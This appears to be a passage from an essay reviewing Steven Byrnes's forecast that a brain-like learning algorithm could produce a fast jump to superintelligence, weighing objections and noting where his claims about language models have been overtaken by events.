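Byrnes expects that once researchers find it, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a system to human level. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research and at most two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. In his forecast, takeoff is fast because the improvements are easy. It doesn't require folding, and self-improvement would only shorten its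 final stage.

Some of his premises are too strong, because the cortex is not uniform, many small genetic changes may separate us from chimpanzees, and much of human invention came from culture. But his main point still holds, because brains do learn things that nobody designed them to learn.

One reply is that natural selection works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 parts, researchers may find them one by one and get a somewhat better system each time. Byrnes could answer that people copying a finished machine don't have to follow the order it developed in. For example, someone rebuilding a modern steam engine piece by piece may not get it to move at all until the last piece is in.

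Another reply is that early versions would be inefficient. Companies with huge data centres could make them useful long before they ran on a graphics card, perhaps by combining them with language models, so progress would be more gradual. Byrnes asks what would hold such a system back for years at a nearly human level, since it could be enlarged, sped up and copied. The obvious candidate is the work of making it efficient, which could be slow even if the system's core is simple. The basic recipe for language models is also short, and developers have spent years improving it. In a July 2026 addition, Byrnes argues that those improvements come largely from language models' reliance on data and computation, and that a brain-like system would not share this reliance.

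Several of his statements about language models are already out of date. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, but a proof was found with AI in November 2026. He also thought that because language models imitate human text, they had no clear way to go far beyond existing human knowledge. New mathematical results have contradicted that. He expected the models to remain research tools like a search engine, which is hard to reconcile with Claude leading a quarter of Anthropic's research work.

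His test for general intelligence was instead whether an AI could start a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. Proving theorems doesn't settle whether language models could do that, and their progress doesn't rule out a simpler and more powerful algorithm. If there is one, AI systems that already do research may well find it, so years of fairly smooth progress could still end in the sharp jump that Byrnes expects.
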